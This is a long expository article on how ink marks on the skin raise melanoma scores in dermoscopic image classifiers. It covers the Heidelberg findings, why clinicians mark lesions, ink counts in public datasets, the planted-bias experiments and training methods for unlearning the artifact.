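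The best evidence that ink raises scores by resembling skin pigment comes from Pfau and colleagues. In their training photographs, ink appeared with 58% of melanomas, 74% of basal cell carcinomas and 76% of actinic keratoses. If the network had learned which diagnoses go with ink, it should have linked ink more strongly to basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis than to melanoma. But the heat maps put more weight on ink in melanomas. To test whether the ink itself looked different between diagnoses, they also trained a network on pictures with everything but the ink blanked out. It did no better than always guessing the most common diagnosis. By elimination, they suggest that the network responds to ink because it resembles skin pigment, and they say that future experiments need to confirm this.

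They also ran a rough version of the bare-skin test. When they replaced everything outside the ink with a uniform colour, the original network's diagnosis stayed the same for 52% of the pictures. A second network, trained on pictures in which ink was equally common in every diagnosis, changed its answer to "other" for 79% of them. Ink alone was often enough to preserve the first network's diagnosis, and balancing the training set seems to have weakened ink's influence. However, the networks classified ordinary photographs, in which ink usually marked a biopsy site, so their behaviour may not carry over to dermoscopy.

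These results make it unlikely that a blue-white veil is the whole explanation, because marks that do not look like one can have a larger effect. The violet colour could still add to the effect of ink. No one appears to have published the simplest test, which is to run Moleanalyzer Pro on the same strokes in several colours.

A method from Janizek and colleagues could help. It uses a separate network to rate how well each of thousands of words, such as "red" or "square", describes each picture. It then finds the pattern inside the target network that varies with each rating, and measures how the output changes when that pattern gets stronger. In tests with artificial pictures in which a feature had become misleading, the method identified the feature's true effect 92% of the time, compared with 18% for an approach that only compared features with the network's answers. With ratings for "purple"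 and "pen mark", a similar analysis might show which of the two raises a melanoma score. It needs access to the inside of the network, so FotoFinder could do this for its own product more easily than outside researchers.

### Why specificity fell so much further than the AUC

Specificity fell steeply while AUC dropped only slightly, which helps show how the ink acts on the score. The last layer of a network like this typically combines the evidence into a single number z and converts it to a score with the formula p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Suppose a nevus scores 0.02, which corresponds to z = −3.9, and a melanoma scores 0.90, or z = 2.2. If ink adds 4 to both z values, the nevus ends up at about 0.53 and the melanoma at 0.998. The nevus has crossed the cut-off but still ranks below the melanoma, whose score rose much less because it was already close to 1.

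The AUC fell somewhat because the ink acted unevenly. It had no visible effect on the scores of some nevi and pushed others close to 1, where they overlap with the scores of melanomas. But the classifier kept most of its ability to rank lesions, so in most pictures the ink seems to have added to the evidence from the mole rather than replaced it.

The scale bars are an example of replacement. With them, the classifier's AUC fell as low as 0.520, barely better than chance at telling nevi from melanomas. Gentian violet never brought the AUC close to that level.

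Young and colleagues distinguish discrimination, which the AUC measures, from calibration, which is whether a classifier's confidence matches how often it is right. One of their classifiers ranked lesions about as well as dermatologists but was overconfident. Its expected accuracy on the veterans' pictures was 90.7%, but its actual accuracy was 77.2%.

Ink similarly made a "malignant" verdict less reliable in Heidelberg. On unmarked skin, the classifier called 39 lesions malignant, and 22 of them (56%) were melanomas. With ink, it called 81 lesions malignant, and 23 of them (28%) were melanomas. A doctor used to the classifier's results on unmarked skin would therefore trust a "malignant" verdict too much when the skin was marked.

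In the scale-bar study, four bars cut specificity to below half, but only two significantly reduced the AUC, so a test based on AUC alone would have missed at least two harmful bars. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei chose the AUC as their main measure because nevi far outnumber melanomas in the test sets, so their result doesn't show how many false alarms the ink would cause at a fixed cut-off.

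## Why do clinicians mark lesions, and what does a mark reveal?

A classifier could learn to use ink as a shortcut for identifying melanoma only if doctors marked melanomas more often than nevi, which depends on why they mark lesions. Surgeons mark where they are about to cut, and dermatologists mark moles that need to be found again, by a colleague or for a photograph. Occasionally, doctors use ink as a diagnostic test. How strongly ink is associated with melanoma varies greatly among these uses.

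### Marks that guide the surgeon

The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals in the United States, has required them to mark surgical sites since 1 July 2004, when its Universal Protocol became mandatory. The protocol aims to prevent operations on the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body. *The 5th anniversary of the "Universal Protocol"* (Stahel, Mehler and colleagues, 2009) describes three steps: staff check the patient's identity and the planned procedure, the surgeon marks the site, and the team pauses for a last check before the first cut. The protocol also covers invasive procedures outside the operating room that require the patient's consent, including those in skin clinics.

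Stahel and colleagues recommend marking the skin at or near the incision site with indelible ink, so that it is clear which lesion the surgeon will operate on. Disinfecting the skin washes off ordinary ink, and they show a forearm on which regular pen vanished during the preparation while permanent marker stayed. A photograph of a mole taken between the marking and the cut will therefore probably include ink.

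The US federal agency that runs Medicare also requires site marking, according to *Standards of Surgical Site Marking* from AORN, the American association of operating-room nurses. *CORESS Feedback*, a British series on surgical errors, refers surgeons to national standards from 2023 and the World Health Organization's surgical checklist, both of which cover marking.

*Pathologist performed fine needle aspirations & implementation of JCAHO Universal Protocol* explains that the American rule does not require a mark if the practitioner stays with the patient from the decision until the procedure starts. A dermatologist who notices a worrying mole and removes it in the same visit can therefore leave it unmarked. Ink is probably more common when one doctor decides to remove a lesion and another removes it, or when weeks pass between the decision and the procedure.

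Weeks often pass between biopsy and surgery, and the site can heal until it is hard to find among old scars and other lesions. *A Multistep Approach to Improving Biopsy Site Identification in Dermatology* (Alam, Lee and colleagues, 2014) cites a study of 333 patients having Mohs surgery, in which the surgeon removes a skin cancer in layers and checks each one under a microscope. Nine percent of the patients could not identify their own biopsy site. Alam and colleagues also interviewed 22 dermatologists, and all but one reported cases in which the wrong site was identified, on average one for every four years of practice.

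They then asked a panel of skin cancer surgeons which of 42 precautions doctors, staff and patients should take. At the visit before surgery, 82% supported circling or otherwise marking the biopsy site, and 93% supported photographing the marked site for the medical records. The American College of Mohs Surgery also recommends photographing the marked site. These percentages measure how many surgeons recommend each step, not how often it is taken.

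By this stage the pathologist has reported on the biopsy, and a patient with a benign result usually has no reason to return for surgery. The sites that surgeons circle and photograph are therefore mostly cancers. A network trained on these photographs could learn a very strong link between ink and malignancy, but the link would be useless for a new patient whose mole has not been diagnosed. This practice may partly explain why ink was so common in the photographs that Pfau and colleagues used, where it usually marked a biopsy site. Few surgical-site photographs would belong in a dermoscopic collection, however, because they show healing scars, usually from far enough away to include a landmark on the body.

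### Marks for a colleague, a camera or the next visit

Ink is more likely to appear in dermoscopic pictures if doctors draw it before the diagnosis. In *Tips and tricks in the dermoscopy of pigmented lesions*, Kaminska-Winciorek and Spiewak (2012) suggest photographing suspicious lesions before removal, for instance with a mobile phone, so that the surgeon can easily mark and identify them. They consider this especially useful in atypical mole syndrome, in which a patient can have more than 300 moles. Doctors can pick out one mole among that many with a circle, but rarely with a written description.

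A photograph that includes several moles can also leave it unclear which one is meant. The Hospitalist's *Biopsy-site photography an easy winner on all counts* reports on 239 routine biopsy-site photographs from a project by the Mohs surgeon Jeremy Etzkorn. Only five were inadequate, and two of those showed several suspicious lesions without a clear mark at the biopsy site.

A mark can also be in the wrong place. *Photographic Confirmation of Biopsy Sites Saves Lives* (Jueng, Desai and Kohli, 2021) describes a 36-year-old veteran with six biopsy sites, one of which was a melanoma on the right side of his mid back. At a new clinic five months later, a nurse practitioner mistakenly circled and photographed a harmless site on his lower back. The surgeon compared the photographs with the biopsy report and operated on the correct site. The circle showed where the nurse practitioner believed the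 melanoma was, and a network that had learned to associate ink with melanoma would have raised its score for the harmless site.

Doctors also mark moles for follow-up. *Review of Non-Invasive Imaging Technologies for Cutaneous Melanoma* describes how photographs let doctors study lesions over time in high-risk patients, including those with many atypical nevi. Someone has to find the same mole again months later, and a dot of ink beside it makes that easier. Doctors monitor moles that worry them, but not enough to remove, and most of these moles turn out to be benign.

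Ink can also be part of the examination. On the palms and soles, pigment usually lies in the furrows of the skin in a benign mole and on the ridges in an early melanoma. When a doctor can't tell which pattern a lesion has, Kaminska-Winciorek and Spiewak recommend the ink furrow test. The doctor spreads liquid ink over the lesion, waits a few seconds and wipes it off. Ink stays in the furrows as thin lines, so the doctor can see whether the pigment follows them. This ink covers the lesion itself, and its presence shows only that the doctor was unsure of the pattern.

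ISIC's photographic standard, which could have kept ink out of diagnostic pictures, does not mention it. *Technique Standards for Skin Lesion Imaging* (Katragadda, Finnane and colleagues, 2017) lists 33 recommendations that ISIC members settled on over five rounds of ratings. Holger Haenssle, later the senior author of the ink study, took part. The closest recommendation is to avoid artifacts on the patient's skin, with jewellery as the example. Another is to centre the lesion with healthy skin around it, which is where a surgeon would put a mark. Panel members disagreed about including a ruler, which some thought essential and others found a distraction from the lesion.

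A clinic that follows both the surgical rule and the photographic standard would have to photograph the mole before marking it. There are few figures on how often clinics mark first, but practice varies. Jueng and colleagues cite a study in which fewer than half of the patients referred for Mohs surgery had clear documentation of the biopsy site. They also estimate that only about 20% of the roughly 150 dermatology departments run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs routinely took photographs before biopsy. The amount of ink in an image collection therefore probably depends heavily on which clinics supplied the pictures.

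### How a mark becomes a label proxy

A label proxy is a feature that stands in for the label because both depend on the same earlier judgement, which for ink is the doctor's suspicion about the lesion.

According to *Malignant Melanoma*, a clinical overview, a doctor who is completely confident that a mole is benign leaves it alone, and the diagnosis of nevus rests on the doctor's opinion. A doctor who has doubts refers the patient or removes the lesion, and then a pathologist makes the diagnosis. The same doubts give doctors a reason to mark the lesion. In the diagram below, each arrow means that one thing influences the next.

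- disease → appearance of the lesion → doctor's suspicion → ink
- doctor's suspicion → excision → pathology report → label
- disease → pathology report

Ink and melanoma labels go together in the data because suspicion leads to both and doctors' suspicions are right more often than chance, not because the ink affects the label. In the Heidelberg experiment, the group drew beside all 107 nevi regardless of appearance, so the ink no longer depended on suspicion. It carried no information about any of the nevi, but their melanoma scores still rose.

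An invented example shows how strong the link can get. Suppose a clinic photographs 2,000 lesions, of which 200 (10%) are melanomas, and its doctors mark 30% of the melanomas and 5% of the nevi. That gives 60 marked melanomas and 90 marked nevi, so 60 of the 150 marked lesions, or 40%, are melanomas. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in odds:

odds after seeing the mark = odds before × (share of melanomas with a mark ÷ share of nevi with a mark)

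The odds that a lesion is a melanoma are 1 to 9 before we know whether it is marked. A mark multiplies those odds by 0.30 ÷ 0.05 = 6, which gives 6 to 9, or 40% again. Among the 1,850 lesions without a mark, 140 are melanomas, or 7.6%.

A network that responded only to ink would reach an AUC of 0.625 on these lesions. Training would push a network toward using the ink because doing so lowers its average penalty. Under the logarithmic formula from earlier, the average penalty is 0.325 if the network scores every lesion 0.10, and 0.298 if it scores marked lesions 0.40 and the rest 0.076. The improvement would also appear on new pictures from the same clinic, so using the ink would make the classifier look better on an ordinary test.

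The doctor gains nothing from this improvement. Suppose she marks a mole because she already puts the chance of melanoma at 40%, and the classifier raises its score in response to her ink. If she takes the score as a second opinion, she treats her own judgement as independent evidence. She multiplies the odds by 6 again, from 6 to 9 up to 36 to 9, and arrives at 80%. Among 100 moles that she rates this way, she would expect 80 melanomas, but there would be only 40.

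Unmarked lesions are a bigger concern in principle. In the example, 70% of the melanomas have no mark, and a network that relies on ink would score them slightly lower. These melanomas include the ones the doctor did not suspect, for which she most needs a second opinion.

A mark can carry information that the picture lacks. *Malignant Melanoma* advises that a change in size, shape or colour over several months should override a reassuring examination. A doctor who hears about such a change may mark an ordinary-looking mole, and the ink records something a network can't get from a single photograph. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Determinants of Surgical Decision-Making in Skin Cancer Screening* examined other possible influences on the decision to operate, including family history of melanoma, childhood sunburn and the number of nevi. Ink could therefore improve a network's predictions even if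 the network interpreted the mole's appearance perfectly, but this may not help the doctor, who already knows the patient's history.

Marking habits alone could hardly justify the largest score increases in Heidelberg. One nevus's score rose from 0.001 to 0.981, which multiplies the odds of melanoma by about 50,000. Even if doctors marked every melanoma, that factor would be correct only if they marked about one nevus in 50,000. If a mark multiplied the odds by six, as in the example, the score should have risen only to about 0.006. This comparison is rough because the classifier's scores are not true probabilities. A much stronger link between marks and melanoma in the training pictures, too much weight on ink, or the ink's resemblance to pigment could each explain the difference.

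### How the choice of lesions changes the link

Surgeons mark benign lesions too, because doctors remove harmless moles as well as cancers and the site-marking rules apply to both. Adler, Cust and colleagues (2023), in their *Reply to* a study of one dermatology practice, argue that the ratio of benign to malignant lesions among those removed is an important measure of how good melanoma screening is.

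This can make the link between ink and melanoma disappear in a collection of excised lesions. The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose doctors examine the same 2,000 lesions and suspect 150 of the 200 melanomas and 225 of the 1,800 nevi. They mark 40% of the lesions they suspect and none of the others, which again gives 60 marked melanomas and 90 marked nevi. They then excise all 375 suspicious lesions and leave the rest.

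| Lesions in the collection | Melanomas with a mark | Nevi with a mark | Factor by which a mark multiplies the odds of melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 | 60 of 200 (30%) | 90 of 1,800 (5%) | 6 |
| Only the excised lesions | 60 of 150 (40%) | 90 of 225 (40%) | 1 |
| Excised lesions plus the nevi left in place | 60 of 150 (40%) | 90 of 1,800 (5%) | 8 |

Every lesion in the excised collection looked suspicious to someone. In this example, disease affects whether a lesion is marked only by changing how suspicious it looks, so when all the lesions are equally suspicious, melanomas and nevi are equally likely to be marked. A network trained on this collection would not classify lesions any better by using ink.

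The link between marks and melanoma returns when developers add the nevi that doctors left in place. It is then even stronger than in the clinic, because the collection lacks the 50 melanomas that nobody suspected. Developers have good reason to add ordinary nevi, since a classifier will have to score them in practice, but adding them could also strengthen the shortcut.

If doctors mark the lesions that worry them most, some of the association between ink and melanoma will remain even among excised lesions. The association could also reverse. A dermatologist might remove an obvious melanoma on the spot, without ink, and circle a doubtful mole for a surgeon to remove next month, which would make ink more common on nevi than on melanomas. The same would happen in a collection with many follow-up photographs if the clinic marks the moles it is watching.

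Combining pictures from different hospitals can also create a link between ink and melanoma that exists at none of the hospitals. Suppose a cancer centre marks half of its lesions regardless of suspicion and contributes 400 melanomas and 600 nevi, while a general clinic never uses ink and contributes 50 melanomas and 950 nevi. Within each hospital, ink is unrelated to the diagnosis. In the combined collection, 44% of the melanomas and 19% of the nevi have marks, so a mark multiplies the odds of melanoma by 2.3. The mark indicates only which hospital the picture came from, not how suspicious a doctor found the lesion. Counting marks separately for each hospital would show this, but a single count for the whole collection would not.

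## Where could the classifier have learned to treat ink as a sign of melanoma?

The most direct way to find out would be to compare how often ink appears in the melanoma and nevus images that Moleanalyzer Pro was trained on. Outsiders can't do this, because the program and its training data are proprietary, as noted by Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei, who wanted to reproduce the Heidelberg result. There also seems to be no published count. Researchers have instead counted ink in public collections, including the ISIC archive, which supplied part of the product's training data.

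### Ink in the public collections

Winkler and colleagues checked 11,472 ISIC pictures and found ink in 52 of 2,169 melanomas (2.4%) and 214 of 9,303 nevi (2.3%). In these pictures, a mark multiplies the odds of melanoma by only 1.04, compared with 6 in the invented clinic of the previous section. The factor is uncertain because only 52 melanomas had ink (95% confidence interval about 0.8 to 1.4), but even 1.4 would make ink a weak clue.

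Scoring these lesions by ink alone would lower a network's average penalty by only about 0.000003, whereas in the invented clinic it lowered the penalty by 0.027, thousands of times as much. The ISIC images alone therefore provided almost no training signal linking ink to melanoma. But they made up less than a tenth of the more than 120,000 images the network learned from, so the count does not cover most of the training data.

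A newer set of annotations covers ISIC 2019, which combines 25,331 dermoscopic pictures from several earlier collections. *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* reports ink in 621 of them (2.5%), close to the 2.3% overall in the Heidelberg count. Three reviewers independently checked the ink annotations. Ink is much rarer than rulers (3,445 pictures) or dark corners (9,187).

The paper does not break the 621 pictures down by diagnosis, but a short program could match them to their diagnoses, because the annotators' outlines are public and each file carries the name of its ISIC picture. It would be worth doing this separately for each of the earlier collections, since pooling pictures from different clinics can create a link between ink and melanoma or hide one. The outlines also show how much ink there is and whether it touches the lesion, which a yes-or-no label leaves out.

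Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, labelled seven kinds of artifact by hand, including ink, in 2,594 ISIC images and 872 images from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection. They found only modest correlations between the artifacts and malignancy. A network might still combine many weak clues into a strong one, but Bissoto and colleagues think the important clues are more probably subtle differences in equipment or procedure that a network can detect but people can't see.

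They also trained networks to detect each artifact. The ink detector reached an AUC of 0.978 on ISIC pictures but only 0.757 on the Atlas. A network can therefore easily learn to recognise ink, although ink may look rather different from one collection to another.

*Artifact-Based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* (2022) uses detectors trained on the same hand labels to infer which ISIC 2019 pictures contain ink and the other artifacts. Inferred labels are unreliable for counting ink by diagnosis because ink is so rare. If a detector found all 621 marked pictures but also wrongly flagged 2% of the others, it would add 494 false detections, and 44% of the pictures it flagged would have no ink. If it made those mistakes mostly on blue-violet pigment, they would be concentrated among the melanomas and create a false link between ink and melanoma. The hand-drawn outlines avoid this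 problem.

Ink is far more common in photographs taken without a dermoscope. Pfau and colleagues found it in 8,319 of their 12,563 training pictures (66%), including 48% of the nevi and 58% of the melanomas. In that collection, a mark multiplies the odds of melanoma against nevus by 1.2, but it makes melanoma slightly less likely against all the other diagnoses together, because ink was even more common on squamous cell carcinomas (68%), basal cell carcinomas and actinic keratoses. Pfau and colleagues also used a network to detect the ink, but a few false detections matter much less when ink is this common.

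Their figures point to a gap in the Heidelberg count, which covers only melanomas and nevi. The malignant group in FotoFinder's current manual also includes basal cell carcinoma, squamous cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis. If the developers grouped the 2018 training images the same way, and if doctors had marked the carcinomas more often than the nevi, the network could have linked ink with the malignant label even though melanomas and nevi had equal amounts of it. Breaking down the 621 marked ISIC 2019 pictures by diagnosis would show whether carcinomas are marked more often than nevi in dermoscopy, since the collection includes all of these diagnoses.

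Doctors could also have marked some lesions more often than others with the same diagnosis because of how they looked. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas*, a study of ordinary close-up photographs, kept pictures with surgical markings in its data. The paper acknowledges a theoretical risk that doctors outlined the more suspicious-looking lesions, meaning the thicker melanomas. Ink could then have helped a network tell invasive melanomas from those still confined to the top layer of the skin, even though the data contained no benign lesions.

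### Two explanations from the Heidelberg group

Winkler and colleagues had suggested that marked melanomas predominated in the training images, but the ISIC count did not support this. To explain how the network could still have learned to use ink, they suggest that the other training images may have contained more ink on melanomas than on nevi, or that the network may give weight to ink only when it appears with certain features of the lesion.

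The explanation based on the other images is simple and fits the ISIC count. Suppose the product's 129,487 training images include all the ISIC pictures, and that doctors had marked 12% of the malignant lesions and 2% of the benign ones in the remaining 118,000 or so. Then 11.3% of malignant and 2.0% of benign lesions in the whole set would have ink, and a mark would multiply the odds of malignancy by 5.6. The ISIC pictures would barely weaken the link. The 12% and 2% are invented, but nothing published rules them out.

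If the classifier had learned to treat ink as a general sign of melanoma in this way, ink should raise the score of almost any mole. That fits the 58 inked nevi that the classifier called malignant better than the 49 that it didn't. Part of the difference could come from the moles' scores without ink. In the previous example of a network's last layer, ink added 4 to the internal value z, which raised a nevus's score from 0.02 to 0.53. Adding 4 to z for a nevus with a score of 0.001 would raise its score only to 0.05, a change too small to matter to a doctor.

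But one Heidelberg nevus went from 0.001 to 0.981, a rise of nearly 11 in z. If ink added that much to every picture, a nevus could stay below the cut-off only by starting below about 0.00002, and 49 nevi are unlikely to have all started that low. So the effect of ink probably varied between pictures, which the explanation so far doesn't account for. The nevi had real ink on the skin beside them, and the strokes probably differed in length, darkness and distance from the mole. Some may have looked more like the ink in the training pictures than others.

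The other explanation is that the variation comes from the moles. A network's later layers combine what earlier layers detect, so it can learn that ink matters beside one kind of lesion and not beside another. It can learn this even if ink is equally common on melanomas and nevi overall. The table below shows an invented split of the real ISIC totals by a hypothetical feature, an irregular pigment network. The bottom row is the Heidelberg count.

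| ISIC pictures | Melanomas with ink | Nevi with ink | Factor by which a mark multiplies the odds of melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular network | 48 of 1,600 (3.0%) | 9 of 1,800 (0.5%) | 6 |
| No irregular network | 4 of 569 (0.7%) | 205 of 7,503 (2.7%) | 0.26 |
| All | 52 of 2,169 (2.4%) | 214 of 9,303 (2.3%) | 1.04 |

A clinic could produce numbers like these if its doctors marked ordinary-looking moles for follow-up but marked irregular lesions mainly when they were already fairly sure of melanoma. A network trained on these pictures would be most accurate if ink raised its scores for irregular lesions and lowered them for regular ones. That would explain why ink had almost no effect on the scores of some Heidelberg nevi and largely determined the scores of others.

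This explanation also has a weakness, because only 57 of the 11,472 pictures in this example show both ink and an irregular network. Those are few examples from which to learn a rule strong enough to move a score from 0.001 to 0.981. Real splits could be more or less lopsided, and nobody has published one. As with the first explanation, much of the effect would probably have to come from the marked pictures in the rest of the training set.

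Researchers could use image editing to test whether the network learned ink as a general sign of melanoma or in combination with lesion features. They could paste one identical stroke beside all 107 nevi, then paste a dozen different strokes beside a single nevus. If the network learned ink as a general sign, most of the variation in scores should come from the strokes. If it learned the combination, nearly every stroke should change the scores of the same nevi, and those nevi should share a visible feature.

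An observation by Bissoto and colleagues fits neither explanation neatly. They took a network trained on ordinary dermoscopic pictures and, for a few chosen pictures, looked up which others the network represented most similarly. The closest matches for a picture with ink included pictures without ink. The network seemed to group pictures by oval outlines, which could come from dark corners, gel bubbles, ink or the border of a large lesion. An arc of ink might therefore affect a score because the network responds to it as it would to the edge of a bigger mole. They judged the grouping by eye from a handful of examples, so this explanation is tentative and needs follow-up.

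### Planting the link on purpose

Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei couldn't examine the product's training data, so they built a training set with the suspected flaw and checked whether it produced the suspected behaviour. They combined 35,574 pictures from the 2017 and 2020 ISIC challenges, choosing those years because artifacts were more common in them. They used a program to find ink by its colours, then checked the results by hand and added the marked pictures that the program had missed.

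They then skewed the set by deleting every benign lesion with ink and making 20 copies of every malignant lesion with ink, each altered at random so that the network would treat it as a new picture. Every inked lesion left in the training data was malignant. They trained the EfficientNet-B3 network six times from different random starting points, choosing it partly because its results came closest to those reported for the commercial product.

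The network was tested on the Heidelberg set, which the Heidelberg group shared. The group confirmed that none of its pictures had come from ISIC, so the network could not have seen them in training. The table compares the network's averages over the six runs with the product's results. The product's accuracy, the share of all 130 lesions classified correctly, follows from the published sensitivity and specificity.

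| | Product, unmarked | Product, marked | Skewed network, unmarked | Skewed network, marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.969 | 0.922 | 0.990 | 0.902 |
| Accuracy at a cut-off of 0.5 | 86.2% | 55.4% | 90.3% | 85.3% |
| Lesions wrong, of 130 | 18 | 58 | about 13 | about 19 |

Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei conclude that they replicated the Heidelberg findings, which is fair for the ranking of lesions. But ink reduced the skewed network's accuracy much less than the product's, by five percentage points compared with 31.

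The difference in accuracy matters because the Heidelberg result was mainly about false alarms. The skewed network made about 19 errors on the marked pictures, so it wrongly flagged at most about 19 of the 107 nevi, compared with 58 for the product. Even a perfect link between ink and malignancy in the training data therefore did not reproduce the product's high number of false alarms.

This could mean that the product's response to ink needed more than a learned link between ink and melanoma, but there are simpler explanations. The two networks differ in design and training images, and one may tend to give higher scores than the other. Accuracy is also a poor measure for this test set. A program that called all 130 lesions benign would be right 82.3% of the time, so 85.3% is only slightly better. Accuracy also doesn't separate false alarms from missed melanomas, and a network that misses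 several melanomas because its scores are low would also give few false alarms.

The strength of the effect also depends on the artifact. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei skewed the same data towards rulers by making 18 copies of each malignant picture with a ruler. The AUC fell from 0.999 without a ruler to 0.831 with one, and accuracy fell from 96.1% to 68.2%. These drops were much larger than those for ink, although the method was similar. Rulers are common in ISIC pictures and ink is rare, so the network probably saw many more different examples of rulers, which may have made the link between rulers and malignancy easier to learn.

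### The missing comparison

The experiment shows that a network with the planted link does worse on marked pictures. It doesn't show how much of the drop the planted link caused, because the paper gives no result on the marked Heidelberg pictures for a network trained on the original ISIC data. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei did train networks on the original data for another part of the study, including one of the same design, but report their results only on other test sets.

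If such a network also fell to an AUC of about 0.90 when they added ink, the copying and deleting would have contributed nothing. The cause would have to be something a network picks up from ordinary training, such as a sensitivity to violet pigment or to outlines. If it stayed at 0.99, the planted link would account for the whole drop. A result in between would mean that each caused part of the drop.

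The same comparison would also help explain the product's response to ink. The natural ISIC pictures hardly link ink with melanoma, so if the Heidelberg group is right to attribute the response to the other training images, a network trained only on the ISIC pictures should ignore ink. If it reacted to ink anyway, the reason could be that ink combines with lesion features or resembles pigment, and there would be less reason to suppose that the proprietary pictures were unusual.

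Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, did include an unskewed network, though they tested a different artifact. They pasted the image of a microscope lens into 0% to 90% of the melanoma pictures in ISIC 2019 and trained a separate network at each of ten levels. Their method estimates how much of the variation inside each layer of a network is explained by each artifact and each diagnosis, after accounting for the others. At the final output, the lens accounted for almost nothing in the network trained without it. Its share rose as more of the melanoma pictures contained the lens, reaching 43% of what the method attributed to the listed artifacts and diagnoses.

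Rane and colleagues also examined the layers between input and output. When they tested the network trained without lenses on pictures that contained some, its early layers registered the lens, as they would any object, but its later layers filtered it out. In a network trained with the lens in 40% of melanoma pictures, a large share of the lens signal reached the output. An unfamiliar object at the edge of a picture therefore need not affect the score, and the lens's effect depended on its link to melanoma in the training data. Ink may behave differently because, unlike a microscope lens, it can look like pigment.

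Rane and colleagues also show why the control has to be a separate network, and why examining the finished network may not be enough. They tested the network that had never seen a lens on sets of pictures in which the lens appeared more and more often with melanoma. A common method, which checks whether the artifact can be read off the network's internal values, attributed up to 12% of the importance to the lens, although the network could not have learned to use it. The lens's importance score rose only because of the correlation in the test pictures. Someone who audited a melanoma classifier this way, with pictures in which ink happened to go with melanoma, could wrongly conclude that it relied on ink.

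Pfau and colleagues came closest to this control for ink itself when they trained a network with ink equally common in every diagnosis. On new photographs, their ordinary network had an average AUC of 0.773 without ink and 0.744 with it. The balanced network scored 0.744 and 0.746, so the gap had closed, but the score on photographs without ink was lower. However, the marked and unmarked photographs showed different lesions, so the ordinary network's gap of 0.03 could partly reflect harder cases among the marked ones. How much the heat maps highlighted ink also varied less between diagnoses in the balanced network, but the reduction was not statistically significant (P = .33).

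### Training a network to unlearn ink

Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei deliberately introduced the link between ink and melanoma to test ways of removing it. The network's layers turn a picture into a list of internal values, called features, and a final step calculates the melanoma score from them. During training, all of the methods they tested attach a small auxiliary classifier to the same features, which learns to detect whether the picture contains ink. If it succeeds, the features contain information about ink, which could affect the melanoma score.

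One method, called Learning Not to Learn, relies on gradient reversal. Training here involves two penalties, one for errors about melanoma (M) and one for errors about ink (K). The auxiliary classifier adjusts its own weights to lower K, as usual. When backpropagation reaches the layers that produce the features, the program flips the sign, so those layers change in the direction that raises K. For a weight w in those layers, the change in one step is

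Δw = −η (∂M/∂w − μ ∂K/∂w),

where η sets the size of the step and μ sets how strongly the network should avoid ink. The auxiliary classifier keeps improving at finding traces of ink, and the feature layers keep changing to remove them while still separating melanomas from nevi. By the end, if training goes well, the auxiliary classifier can do little better than guess. Learning Not to Learn also includes a term that rewards features from which the auxiliary classifier can draw only uncertain conclusions.

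Turning a Blind Eye, the second method, uses a confusion loss instead of gradient reversal. The loss penalises the feature layers when the auxiliary classifier is confident that ink is either present or absent. If the auxiliary classifier outputs a probability q that ink is present, the loss is −½[ln q + ln(1 − q)], which has its minimum of 0.69 at q = 0.5 and rises to 1.20 at q = 0.9. The program alternates between training the auxiliary classifier to find ink and training the feature layers to confuse it. A third version combines the confusion loss with gradient reversal.

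Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei trained all three on the skewed data and tested them on the Heidelberg set.

| Training method | AUC, unmarked | AUC, marked | Accuracy, marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.990 | 0.902 | 85.3% |
| Learning Not to Learn | 0.991 | 0.957 | 90.6% |
| Turning a Blind Eye | 0.998 | 0.917 | 83.6% |
| Confusion loss with gradient reversal | 0.998 | 0.949 | 91.5% |

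Learning Not to Learn recovered more than half of the AUC lost to ink, and none of the methods lowered the AUC on unmarked pictures. The two methods with gradient reversal improved both measures. The evidence for Turning a Blind Eye is much weaker because its gain of 0.015 in AUC is smaller than the spread between its six runs, and its accuracy on marked pictures was lower than with no unlearning. Every method still did worse with ink than without it, so the planted link was weaker but still present.

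It is less clear whether unlearning ink helps on other pictures. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei also applied the methods to a larger network, ResNeXt-101, trained on the original ISIC data, and tested it on five other image sets. These included dermoscopic pictures and ordinary photographs of the same lesions from the Atlas, photographs from the Asan hospital in Seoul, and MClass, a benchmark of 100 dermoscopic pictures and 100 photographs that dermatologists had also classified. The values are AUCs.

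| Test set | No unlearning | Learning Not to Learn | Turning a Blind Eye | Confusion loss with gradient reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, dermoscopic | 0.819 | 0.737 | 0.788 | 0.758 |
| Atlas, photographs | 0.616 | 0.589 | 0.658 | 0.583 |
| Asan, photographs | 0.768 | 0.631 | 0.768 | 0.679 |
| MClass, dermoscopic | 0.853 | 0.731 | 0.889 | 0.819 |
| MClass, photographs | 0.744 | 0.799 | 0.851 | 0.774 |

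Learning Not to Learn worked best on the Heidelberg set but did worst here. It lowered the AUC on four of the five sets, by as much as 0.137, while Turning a Blind Eye raised it on three and lowered it on one. Each MClass set has only 20 malignant lesions, so a few of them can change the result considerably, but the losses on the Atlas and Asan sets are harder to explain this way.

The ISIC count may explain this. If ink is barely associated with melanoma in the original pictures, unlearning ink can't help much. A network that has to hide every trace of violet strokes may also become less sensitive to blue-violet pigment or dark, sharp edges, which do help to identify melanoma. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei don't test this, and they leave the question of why some methods suit some tasks to future work.

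Bissoto and colleagues had less success with Learning Not to Learn two years earlier. They tried to make a network unlearn all seven of their artifacts at once and tested it on "trap sets", in which the artifacts appear with malignant lesions in the training pictures and with benign lesions in the test pictures, or the reverse. A network that relies on the artifacts therefore does badly. An ordinary network, ResNet-18, reached an AUC of 0.447 on the trap test, worse than chance, and unlearning raised this only to 0.514. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei object that the study never tested the seven auxiliary classifiers one at a time, so one of them could have interfered with the rest. Their own results support this to some extent, since combining two often worked less well than using one.

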